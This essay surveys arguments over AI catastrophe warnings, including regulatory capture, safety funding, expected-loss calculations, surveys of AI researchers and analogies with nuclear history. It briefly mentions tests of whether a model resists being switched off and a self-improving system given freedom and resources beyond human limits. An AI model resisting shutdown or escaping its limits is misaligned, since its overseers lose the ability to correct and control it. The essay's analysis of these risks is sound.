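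Critics can point to a gap between the warnings of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the policies he proposes. He thinks powerful AI may be only a year or two away and warns that people could lose control of it, but he asks governments to begin with laws that require transparency. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* says that by his own timetable this caution "looks dangerously naive". Someone who suspects regulatory capture would call it convenient, since publishing documents burdens a developer much less than obeying binding limits. Amodei argues that strict rules written too early could become "safety theater", and that transparency would supply the evidence for better ones.

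Export controls are a stronger example. The AI Now Institute says the idea of keeping dangerous AI from China has led to increasingly aggressive export restrictions. These protect American AI developers, some of whom have warned loudly about AI, from Chinese competition. But ordinary military rivalry would also explain the controls, and they hurt Nvidia, which wants to sell its chips in China.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives in the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy by downplaying risks. They think technology executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful, whatever they say about extinction. The bill that Newsom vetoed also fits the capture theory poorly, because it would have put its burdens on the largest models. One of his objections was that it ignored smaller ones.

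Warnings of catastrophe can also hurt the companies that issue them. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and that within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. If Anthropic's own warnings contributed to that order, they were a poor way to market its models.

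The evidence shows that AI executives have officials' attention, which is a condition for regulatory capture, but not that they gained it through alarm about AI. Apart from export controls, there is little sign of rules that favour the companies giving the warnings.

### Safety money and speculative work

The fourth alleged harm is that money meant to make AI safe goes to problems that may never exist. *The AI Con* (2025), a net.wars review of Bender and Hanna's book, reports their complaint that doomers promote AI safety with "fake scenarios", such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine that destroys everything because someone told it to make paperclips. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, reports Vinsel's 2024 complaint that researchers who say they care about harm prefer to study the latest hyped technology over technologies that are hurting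 people now.

In a related criticism from within AI research, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the idea of AGI is so contested that it makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. Safety research could have the same problem, because researchers can't tell whether a defence against AGI works unless they agree on what AGI is.

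Some people who expect serious trouble from AI also dislike science-fiction scenarios about it. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer suing several AI companies over copyright, thinks the risk of a catastrophe is growing. But in *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) writes that science-fiction stories are "primarily a vessel for fear" and do not point to realistic changes in policy.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a more careful version of the objection: research on machines taking over needs little extra money, because every AI disaster would involve some human failing, such as recklessness or poor oversight, that we have good reason to correct anyway. They answer that people may have to study such disasters to learn which failings matter most, and that humanity might get only one chance to respond to a superintelligence.

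All work on preventing a first disaster is speculative in one sense, because the disaster has not happened, but that is no objection to it. A better objection is that nobody could ever find out whether the work had succeeded. This applies to a thought experiment about paperclips, but much less to a laboratory test of whether a model resists being switched off.

### Do the people who warn have something to sell?

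Many people with nothing to sell also warn of catastrophe, which would be hard to explain if the warnings were only salesmanship. Some have left AI companies, where they would have been better placed to profit from hype. Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise it freely, as Swoboda and colleagues note. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, abruptly resigned and wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, according to Axios.

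Hanna replies that the doomers and boosters are often the same people or move in the same circles. Her example in the KQED interview was *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which humanity dies. She said its lead author works at OpenAI, but Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from the company in 2024, a year before the scenario appeared. People without a product to sell may still want donations, readers or fame, and sincere people can be wrong, but salesmanship does not explain why people with nothing to sell hold these views.

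The view is more plausible when applied to companies that sell AI while warning about it, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but even there the evidence is mixed. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. A company that profited from seeming dangerous would have little reason to do this, although it might welcome talk of vast future dangers while hiding specific present ones.

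These objections do not refute the AI Now Institute's version, which is about the effect of the warnings and does not require anyone to be lying. A sincere warning could still impress investors. In 2023, the year of the open letters, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused the growth. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both impressed investors and alarmed researchers.

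### A position that rejects both doom and dismissal

Bender and Hanna's case depends partly on a low opinion of the technology. Bender calls a language model a "synthetic text extruding machine" and says it does not do what its sellers promise. That opinion has become much harder to defend as AI has improved, and a critic can reject predictions of doom without sharing it.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out such a position in November 2026, when they announced STABL, a new non-profit research group. They chart views of AI on two axes, one for how seriously a view takes AI's power to transform society and the other for how seriously it takes the bottlenecks that slow this down, such as regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change.

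The three researchers say that many AI executives take AI's power seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to remove them. They say the same of some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe. The researchers therefore agree with Bender that the enthusiasts and the fearful share a worldview. People in the opposite corner of the chart understand the bottlenecks well but treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from AI.

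Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously, and they use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. Sceptics answer that testing drugs on people is the slow part, and usually stop there. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the delay, but ask whether better rules and computer simulation could make testing faster. They regard aligning AI with human intentions as only one of many defences against risk, and think society most neglects resilience, its ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

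Their position depends on the bottlenecks lasting. If AI could soon automate AI research, it might improve faster than institutions could adapt, and resilience might come too late. They take this possibility seriously and test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected research papers by leading AI agents, and the three see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so those results could soon be out of date.

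### Does alarm repel money or attract it?

Atkinson said that alarm drives money away from AI, and the AI Now Institute says that it brings money in. Both claims cannot be true of the same funder at the same time. Huang made both kinds of claim within a year, saying in January that fear was deterring investors and in September that it was creating demand for security products.

Warnings of catastrophe could attract some funders and deter others. A legislator who votes for AI research may be blamed for any harm and has little to gain from its success. An investor shares in the profits, while most of the harm would fall on others. A defence ministry may fund a technology because it is dangerous, especially if a rival might get it first. During the Cold War, AI's founders used large claims to win money from a defence establishment that wanted to beat the Soviets, according to Literary Hub's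 *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*.

In that case, the figure for total funding could hide the damage. Stanford HAI's data for 2024 imply about $5.9 billion of American public money for AI and $110 billion of private investment. Suppose alarm had halved the public money and raised private investment by 3 per cent. Public funding would have fallen by about $3 billion and private investment risen by $3.3 billion, so total funding would have grown slightly even as university laboratories closed. Atkinson's claim about legislators and the AI Now Institute's claim about investors would both have been correct.

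The effect of a warning also depends on its content. A government has a reason to build superintelligence sooner if it is warned that China might build it first, but not if it is warned that nobody will be able to control it. Politicians can easily turn a warning about control into one about China.

Talk of immense power may also attract investors at first, then repel them once an accident or a strict law means the danger costs them money. But if investors leave because the products disappoint them, that supports the charge of hype rather than Atkinson's claim about fear.

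Warnings of extinction may have little effect on legislators or investors. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages have not produced lasting public action, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If voters are not very frightened of extinction, legislators face less pressure to act on it. Investors may care more about what AI can do and what customers will pay for it than about estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

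## The view that advanced AI deserves attention on the scale of nuclear risk

Whether warnings attract or repel investors has little bearing on how much to spend against the danger. Three days after ITIF named its Luddite candidates in December 2015, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, published a reply that refocused the argument on the danger. Others have since gone further and asked governments to take AI as seriously as nuclear war.

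### The reply to ITIF

Russell and Tegmark answered three claims they found in ITIF's report. The first was that the people promoting safety research were Luddites. They replied that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed that agenda in open letters. They added that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founders of computer science and control theory, had also seen that superhuman machines could cause problems, so ITIF would have to call them Luddites too. Russell and Tegmark wrote that they did not want to slow AI research and meant to ensure that it continued by keeping AI beneficial.

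That is a good answer to the insult, but it does not show that the worry is justified. The aims have also changed since. Russell signed the 2023 letter that asked for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in 2025 Tegmark's institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Atkinson could fairly say that they now want something much closer to what he accused them of wanting. They could answer that AI has improved faster than safety research. In 2023 Russell told Time's Henshall that general-purpose AI now seemed likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe.

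ITIF's second claim was that trying to stop an arms race in autonomous weapons would harm AI research and national security. Russell and Tegmark pointed to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and whose sciences flourished afterwards. The comparison works well for weapons, since a ban on nerve gas leaves most of chemistry unaffected, but less well for a ban on superintelligence, which some AI companies are openly trying to build.

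They also accused Atkinson of suggesting that scientists should conceal dangers to humanity if revealing them might cost the field money. This was a little unfair, because he was complaining about Musk's language, but they were right that scientists should not conceal such dangers. Legislators who vote on a research budget need to know what could go wrong, which is also why researchers should not exaggerate the dangers.

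The third claim was that long-term safety research was unnecessary and might reduce funding. Atkinson had written that nobody should debate whether superhuman AI was "a long, long way off". Russell and Tegmark answered that AI researchers did debate it, with estimates ranging from "not very far off" to never. They also thought the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer, and if so, the work had to start decades before anyone needed the results. They added that AI investment was still rising, and that failures to control AI could themselves slow the field.

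Suppose that the safety problem takes 30 years to solve and that superhuman AI will most likely arrive in a century. If researchers were sure of that date, they could wait 70 years to start. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance that it arrives within 30 years, waiting could leave them without a solution when it does. The time to start therefore depends on the earliest plausible arrival, and the guesses at the Washington panel began at five years. The drawback of starting early is that researchers in 2015 did not know what kind of system they would have to control, so some of their work may not apply to today's models. This is a reason to begin with a small programme, and the sums in the reply were small, at $10 million from Musk and a further $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation.

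The answers have taken a long time so far. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. His remark suggests that ten years was not too long a lead, though it does not show that the early work helped.

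### Two more replies in 2016

ITIF's award drew another reply in February 2016, later posted on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* compared the prize with the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave out every month from 1975 to 1988 to shame what he considered wasteful public spending, often on research. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, thought that fear of this humiliation had discouraged people from taking the risks that discovery requires. The post called it ironic that a think tank devoted to innovation had copied the practice.

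If Atkinson was right that legislators avoid research that might embarrass them, a mock prize could reduce funding for safety research just as alarm could reduce funding for AI. There is no more evidence for one effect than for the other, and the post's author thought hardly anyone had noticed the awards. The author also asked whether people who supported the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty or the Montreal Protocol, which removed ozone-destroying chemicals from commercial use, were Luddites. The author conceded that some alarms are bogus, including those about vaccines, but thought critics should point out the errors instead of mocking the people who make them.

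In April 2016, Nature's editors wrote in *Anticipating artificial intelligence* that machines which outperform people at everything might improve themselves beyond human control, and that this extreme scenario "cannot be discounted". But they called it misleading to treat every concern about AI as a concern about that scenario, and considered mass surveillance, attacks on automated infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons more immediate risks. They also took permanent mass unemployment seriously and accused ITIF of "fanciful futurism", according to Symons in *Artificial concerns?*. Nature therefore defended the people who warned about AI, but not the idea that extinction should come first. By 2023, its editors were telling readers to stop talking about doomsday.

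### The extinction statement of 2023

The open letter of January 2015 did not mention extinction, which is the main subject of the best-known statement since then. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published that statement, a single sentence of 22 words, on 30 May 2023. Its signatories want reducing the risk that AI wipes out humanity to be "a global priority", alongside work on other dangers to whole societies, and they name nuclear war and pandemics as examples.

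*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the first day. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Russell, Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, also signed. Some signatories knew the other risks well, such as Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) noted that the leaders of Meta had not signed.

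The sentence is short on purpose. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to show them how many others shared it. A more specific sentence would have lost signatures, so this one gives no probability or date, does not explain how AI might kill everyone, and proposes no law or budget. A signatory could put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 50 per cent, and could want a ban, a treaty or just more research grants.

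The press release went further than the one-sentence statement. Its headline described the risk itself as "on scale with nuclear war", whereas the signatories had agreed only about its priority. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed "the same level of effort". Many signatories may have agreed with him, but the statement did not call for equal effort.

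A later statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was more specific, though it also did not request a particular sum. In it, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

### ITIF's objection

In *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, the economist Tyler Cowen treated the one-sentence 2023 statement on AI extinction risk as a publicity stunt and expected it to produce more backlash than agreement. He objected first to the word "extinction."

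In ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), senior fellow David Moschella objected to the comparisons. He argued that AI is not like a virus, because people want to use it, and not like a bomb, because it is not primarily a military technology. Fear of retaliation has restrained the nuclear powers, and he expected military AI to become part of that balance. He thought climate change was a much better comparison because AI, like fossil fuels, is useful and widespread, and he expected its harms to build up over time. Decades of climate warnings, panels and summits had led to gradual change, and he recommended the same path for AI.

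Most of Moschella's points don't address what the signatories agreed to. They ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, but did not claim that it works like either. Pandemics and nuclear war themselves have little in common apart from the number of people they could kill. The points do apply to Hendrycks's comments on cooperation, because those comments depend on how closely AI resembles nuclear technology.

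His climate comparison is also an odd one to offer people who fear irreversible harm. Russell had cited climate change at the 2015 panel because it has a point of no return. Gradual political change is enough only if the damage is also gradual or repairable, and the two sides disagree about whether that is true of AI.

Moschella had a stronger point about evidence. He wrote that he had listened to the signatories explain themselves in interviews and heard only familiar fears, such as students cheating on essays. The 2023 sentence contains no evidence, so anyone who accepts it is trusting the signatories. But Moschella gave no evidence for his own forecast that machines would not surpass human intelligence generally "for a very long time, if ever". By July 2026, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

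### What a billion dollars would buy

Calling something a priority does not tell a government how much to spend on it. The usual way to work that out is to estimate the expected loss, meaning the average loss over everything that might happen, and then ask how much of it the money would prevent:

benefit = chance of catastrophe × loss × fraction of the risk that the money removes

If the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 1 per cent, and $1 billion of safety research cuts that risk by a hundredth, to 0.99 per cent, the research has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of preventing extinction. With 8 billion lives at stake, that saves 800,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each. If the chance of catastrophe is only 0.001 per cent, the same proportional reduction saves 800 lives on average, at $1.25 million each.

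Whether that is cheap depends on the comparison. The best health charities in poor countries save a life for a few thousand dollars, which is more than $1,250 but far less than $1.25 million. American regulators, however, routinely approve safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved, so even $1.25 million is acceptable by that standard. The cost falls to $250 per life at the 5 per cent chance that Soares mentioned.

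All these figures assume that spending a billion dollars would remove 1% of the risk, and nobody knows whether it would. The table shows the cost per expected life saved if it removes less.

| Chance of catastrophe | $1 billion removes 1/100 of the risk | 1/10,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $125 | $12,500 | $1.25 million |
| 5% | $250 | $25,000 | $2.5 million |
| 1% | $1,250 | $125,000 | $12.5 million |
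| 0.001% | $1.25 million | $125 million | $12.5 billion |

The expected benefit of safety research depends as much on the fraction of the risk it removes as on the chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent but thinks the research hardly works can reach the same estimate as someone who puts it at 0.001 per cent and thinks the research works well. People argue far more about the chance of catastrophe than about how well the research works.

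The fraction could even be negative. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but could not prevent the fall, so giving it would make the fall worse. In the same way, they argue, safety measures that prevent small AI failures may let AI become more powerful before the first serious one. They present this as a puzzle and challenge readers to find the false premise.

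The most obvious premise to question is that disaster is certain. If good enough safety work might prevent a disaster, it can be worth doing even if it makes any disaster that still happens worse. The three philosophers doubt that safety work can be that good, because it depends on fallible people and has to be nearly perfect, while doing damage takes no precision. Their argument is most convincing for work that makes AI more useful as well as safer, since companies can then deploy stronger systems sooner. It is much weaker against research that shows a system is too dangerous to release.

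### Why equal stakes do not mean equal budgets

Even if nuclear war and AI each had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, they would not necessarily deserve equal budgets. The next billion should go wherever it removes more risk, which depends on how tractable each problem is and how much people already spend on it.

Governments have worked to prevent nuclear war for decades and have probably taken many of the cheapest precautions. If another $1 billion removed only a thousandth of the nuclear risk, it would save a life for every $12,500 spent. If $1 billion for AI safety removed a hundredth of the AI risk, it would do ten times as much good. But if AI safety researchers had few promising ideas and the same sum removed only one ten-thousandth of the AI risk, saving a life would cost $125,000, and the money should go to preventing nuclear war.

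Soares complained in 2015 that very little effort went into making machines conform to human goals. In a neglected field, the first grants can go to the best ideas, and later grants have to go to weaker ones. This is a good argument for increasing a small budget, but it does not establish that the budget should grow until it matches what governments spend on nuclear risks. The returns may fall long before then, or they may stay high well past that point if safety turns out to require expensive experiments on the largest models.

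### Tiny and unknowable chances

The calculation has a weakness that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger asks for a wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely the promise is, the mugger can always raise the reward until handing over the wallet looks worthwhile. Arguments about extinction can have the same weakness, because some people count everyone who might ever live as well as the 8 billion alive now. If extinction would prevent a hundred trillion future lives, even a 0.001 per cent chance of it makes safety research cost only $100 per life. But anyone who describes another way the world could end could make the same calculation, and the government cannot fund them all.

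This objection is decisive against someone who admits that the chance is tiny and relies on the size of the loss, but few prominent advocates of AI safety argue this way. Soares spoke of a 5 per cent chance, and at that probability the argument works without counting any future generations.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures that range from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If a billion dollars removes a hundredth of the risk, the cost per life saved is more than $125,000 on LeCun's estimate and about $12.50 on Yampolskiy's. The estimates differ partly because people use the word "doom" for extinction, for permanent loss of power and for other disasters. But definitions cannot explain most of the difference,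 and there is no record of past extinctions by AI to check the estimates against.

Refusing to use such numbers does not avoid guesswork, because a government that spends nothing on AI safety is also guessing that the risk is small or that the money would not help. AI Impacts, which runs the best-known survey of AI researchers, makes this point in its *FAQ* and describes its respondents' answers as rough estimates. It recommends studying the risk more urgently and carefully rather than acting on the exact numbers. This seems right, because a large uncertainty that research could reduce is a reason to fund the research, though it is a weaker reason to commit a budget as large as the one for nuclear risk.

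### What AI researchers think

Since nobody can measure the chance, people on every side quote what AI researchers believe. One popular figure comes from a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, in which 36 per cent agreed or weakly agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of an all-out nuclear war. Cappelen and colleagues cite it, by way of Stanford's AI Index, to show how often people rank AI with nuclear weapons. But "plausibly" could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in three, so the answers don't provide a probability for the calculation. Not everyone who fears a catastrophe of that size would expect extinction, either.

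In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 of them, or 15 per cent, took part. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent from 1,321 people. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. The choice between the two matters for the budget, since the cost per life in the earlier example is $250 at the median and $77 at the mean.

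Critics object to the question itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that they promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. People unused to probabilities may also write 5 per cent when they mean "very unlikely". The wording combines extinction with disempowerment, which some respondents may consider much more likely.

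Worried people may also have been more willing to answer. Such self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the audience answered a similar question and gave a mean of 50.5 per cent. To limit this bias, AI Impacts paid participants and did not mention risk in the invitation. The median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of superhuman machines. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result, but it also means that the median reflects the opinions of many people who had hardly considered the subject.

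A larger survey seems to contradict it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024. Asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 per cent named existential risk. More named malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) or jobs (7 per cent). Most of the researchers (87 per cent) thought that AI's benefits at least balance its risks.

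Its response rate is lower than the AI Impacts survey's. The team invited 99,516 people and reports a rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5 per cent of those invited finished it, and the analysis covers about 4 per cent. The team offered no payment and asked its questions only in English. How the team sorted the answers also matters, because another 4 per cent of respondents named alignment and control, which the team counted separately from existential risk although the two worries overlap.

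The two results are compatible. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues call their 3 per cent figure a corrective to the focus on speculative risks. It shows that few researchers put extinction first, but not that they think the chance is negligible. The expected-loss argument requires only that the chance be more than tiny, even if extinction is nobody's main worry.

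Opinion may have shifted since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers can want this for many reasons, so the result is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

Evan Hubinger, who helps to lead alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the risk from present models was low but that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10 per cent, according to Common Dreams. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Both know the newest systems better than most survey respondents do. But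 people often choose to work on safety because they already fear a catastrophe, so safety researchers' estimates are not typical of the field.

Almost all of these questions are about the chance of catastrophe, and very few are about what money could do to reduce it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer to the second topic. It asked 272 experts in 37 countries how severe the harm from each of a range of AI risks would be in two scenarios, one of which assumed that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Comparing the answers gives a rough idea of how much the experts expect such efforts to help. But the questions covered only the next five years, and Russell and Tegmark had expected the hardest problems to take decades.

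## How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI, so people who argue about how much to spend on reducing it often reason from nuclear history instead. Some use that history to show that experts misjudge what is possible. Others use it to show that a technology can escape its makers' control, or that scientists should calculate a risk before taking it. Each comparison has to be judged separately, and some have little bearing on how much to spend.

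### Rutherford's "moonshine"

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, was irritated when he read about the speech in a newspaper. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, or at most a few days later, while crossing a London street.

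Rutherford was talking about experiments that fired protons at atoms. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so nearly all the protons missed, and accelerating them took far more energy than the few hits released. Szilard thought of using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. A neutron has no charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could break up two more atoms and free four neutrons, and the number would keep doubling. After 80 doublings, which take less than a millionth of a second in a bomb, there would be about a million billion billion neutrons, roughly two for every atom in a quarter of a kilogram of uranium.

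An essay in the online magazine UnHerd applies the story to AI. The chemist Frederick Soddy had argued since 1909 that atoms could release enormous energy, and Rutherford disagreed. The essay argues that someone in 1933 who could not judge the physics should have been uncertain and frightened by that uncertainty. It draws the same conclusion about AI, now that Geoffrey Hinton says AI could kill everyone and Yann LeCun calls the idea preposterous.

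But Rutherford was right that protons were not a practical way to release nuclear energy. The physics blog post Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011) says that using them would be about as efficient as fuelling an engine with antimatter made in a particle accelerator. He may not have believed his broader claim, though. Ord notes that Rutherford privately told a War Office minister of a hunch that nuclear energy might one day have a decisive effect on war. An eminent scientist's public statements may therefore be a poor guide to the danger, whether they dismiss it or warn of it.

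Szilard did not have the answer either. On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein examines the patent application Szilard filed for the chain reaction in 1934. Much of the application describes a reaction between carbon and beryllium that depends on a particle made of two neutrons bound together. That reaction would not have worked. Szilard also suggested that some element might release two separate neutrons for each one it absorbed, but he had no evidence that any did. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss him as something of a crank until December 1938, when the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of the nucleus, in uranium.

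Ord writes that history is "littered with examples" of ideas that prominent scientists ridiculed shortly before they came true, and concludes that an expert's dismissal is weaker evidence than people think. Measuring how weak it is would require counting the ridiculed ideas that were wrong as well. The physicists who showed no interest in Szilard's beryllium, for example, were correct, but their story is rarely told. Suppose that one alarming idea in ten is right, and that experts dismiss 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 40 per cent of the right ones. Out of 100 ideas they dismiss 72 wrong ones and 4 right ones, so dismissal halves an idea's chance of being right, from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent, which is still not negligible. These percentages are invented, and the Rutherford story cannot be used to estimate the real ones.

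Fermi's opinion is a better parallel for the argument about AI budgets. In 1939, after the discovery of fission, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about Szilard's idea, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" He explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent, and Rabi objected that 10 per cent was not remote. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, which accompanies Nate Soares's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the exchange. Soares had made the same point about 5 per cent at the Washington panel. However, physicists in 1939 could test whether uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and they did so within a few months.

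Szilard had wanted to run such experiments much earlier. In the mid-1930s he asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000, then about $10,000, to have someone test all 92 known elements. Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The grant would have paid for capability research, even though Szilard feared the result. The survey would have reached uranium, and if it had revealed the chain reaction, Germany might have learned about it years before the war. The failed request is therefore not a clear example of a neglected warning that deserved a small grant.

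### Chain reactions and self-improving AI

People also compare AI self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction. If an AI system can design a slightly better system, which can then design a better one still, AI ability might grow as suddenly as the number of neutrons in a bomb. Writers call this an intelligence explosion.

In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) objected that the comparison makes AI researchers sound as if they were handling "Smartonium", a substance that explodes once enough of it is in one place. Uranium behaves rather like that, but connecting many AI programs does not make them take over the world. Dietterich argued that an intelligence explosion would require someone to build a very particular kind of system that repeats four steps.

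The system would first have to do experiments, because reasoning alone produces little new knowledge outside fields such as mathematics. It would have to use the results to discover shortcuts for problems that otherwise become impossibly slow to solve as they grow. It would then have to design new computers and algorithms that use these shortcuts. Finally, it would have to give those machines the freedom and resources to begin the process again. Dietterich thought only this last step was dangerous. He knew of no system that had done it, and he expected it to be easy to prevent, since engineers limit the resources of untested machines every day.

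He was right that the danger does not come from piling up intelligence in one place, but his reassurance is less convincing now. In 2015 he wrote that almost nobody used AI to design new algorithms, and he saw that step as a possible place to impose controls. The leading companies now think they may be close to automating AI research, including the design of algorithms. An engineer can still limit what a new system may use, but a company that earns more from a system that works unsupervised has a reason to raise the limit.

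The comparison is most useful as a guide to what people should measure, which is whether each round of self-improvement adds more or less than the last. A chain reaction grows if each split atom causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. Something similar applies to self-improvement. Suppose an AI system raises its own ability by 10 points on some scale, and each later round adds 80 per cent as much as the round before. The total gain never exceeds 50 points. If each round instead adds 120 per cent as much, the tenth round alone adds about 52.

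Physicists could measure their ratio. In April 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published the number of neutrons released per fission, which was high enough for a chain reaction. AI researchers have no agreed scale for measuring ability, and their ratio could change from one round to the next as improvements became harder to find or needed more computing power. This is a reason to fund better measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, but it does not show that the ratio is above one. Dietterich's conclusion also supports spending on safety, since he wanted people to understand new systems before granting them autonomy, and that takes research.

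Stuart Russell's comparison does not depend on sudden growth. In a 2015 interview with the journal Science, which Sophos News' *Artificial Intelligence expert likens AI dangers to nuclear weapons* quotes, he said that nuclear technology first attracted interest because it promised an inexhaustible supply of energy. He saw "a reasonable analogy between unlimited amounts of energy and unlimited amounts of intelligence", since both seem wonderful until one considers the risks. The main risk he saw was the mismatch of goals that he also described at the Washington panel. It might arise from a race between companies or countries, or develop so slowly that people became dependent and enfeebled without noticing.

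Russell wanted AI students to think about human values as nuclear fusion researchers think about containment. In a fusion reactor, magnetic fields or some other means must hold the hot fuel together, or the reaction stops, so nobody has to persuade researchers to spend money on containment. An ordinary fission reactor, however, would produce just as much electricity without the shield around it. Companies will pay to make AI safe anyway if the work is like containing a fusion reaction, but they may not if it is more like building the shield. In that case, there is a much stronger argument for public money or for rules that make companies pay. Both kinds of work exist in AI, since a chatbot that follows instructions well may still have hidden faults that its customers never notice.

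### The calculation before the first test

In the summer of 1942, a group of American physicists under Robert Oppenheimer was studying whether an atomic bomb could set off a larger explosion in hydrogen fuel. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that the heat might also make nuclei in the air or the sea fuse. If this released enough heat to make nuclei in the nearby air fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk this.

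The physicists calculated that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work and said in a 1982 interview that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Teller himself set out the full argument against ignition in a 1946 report with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin.

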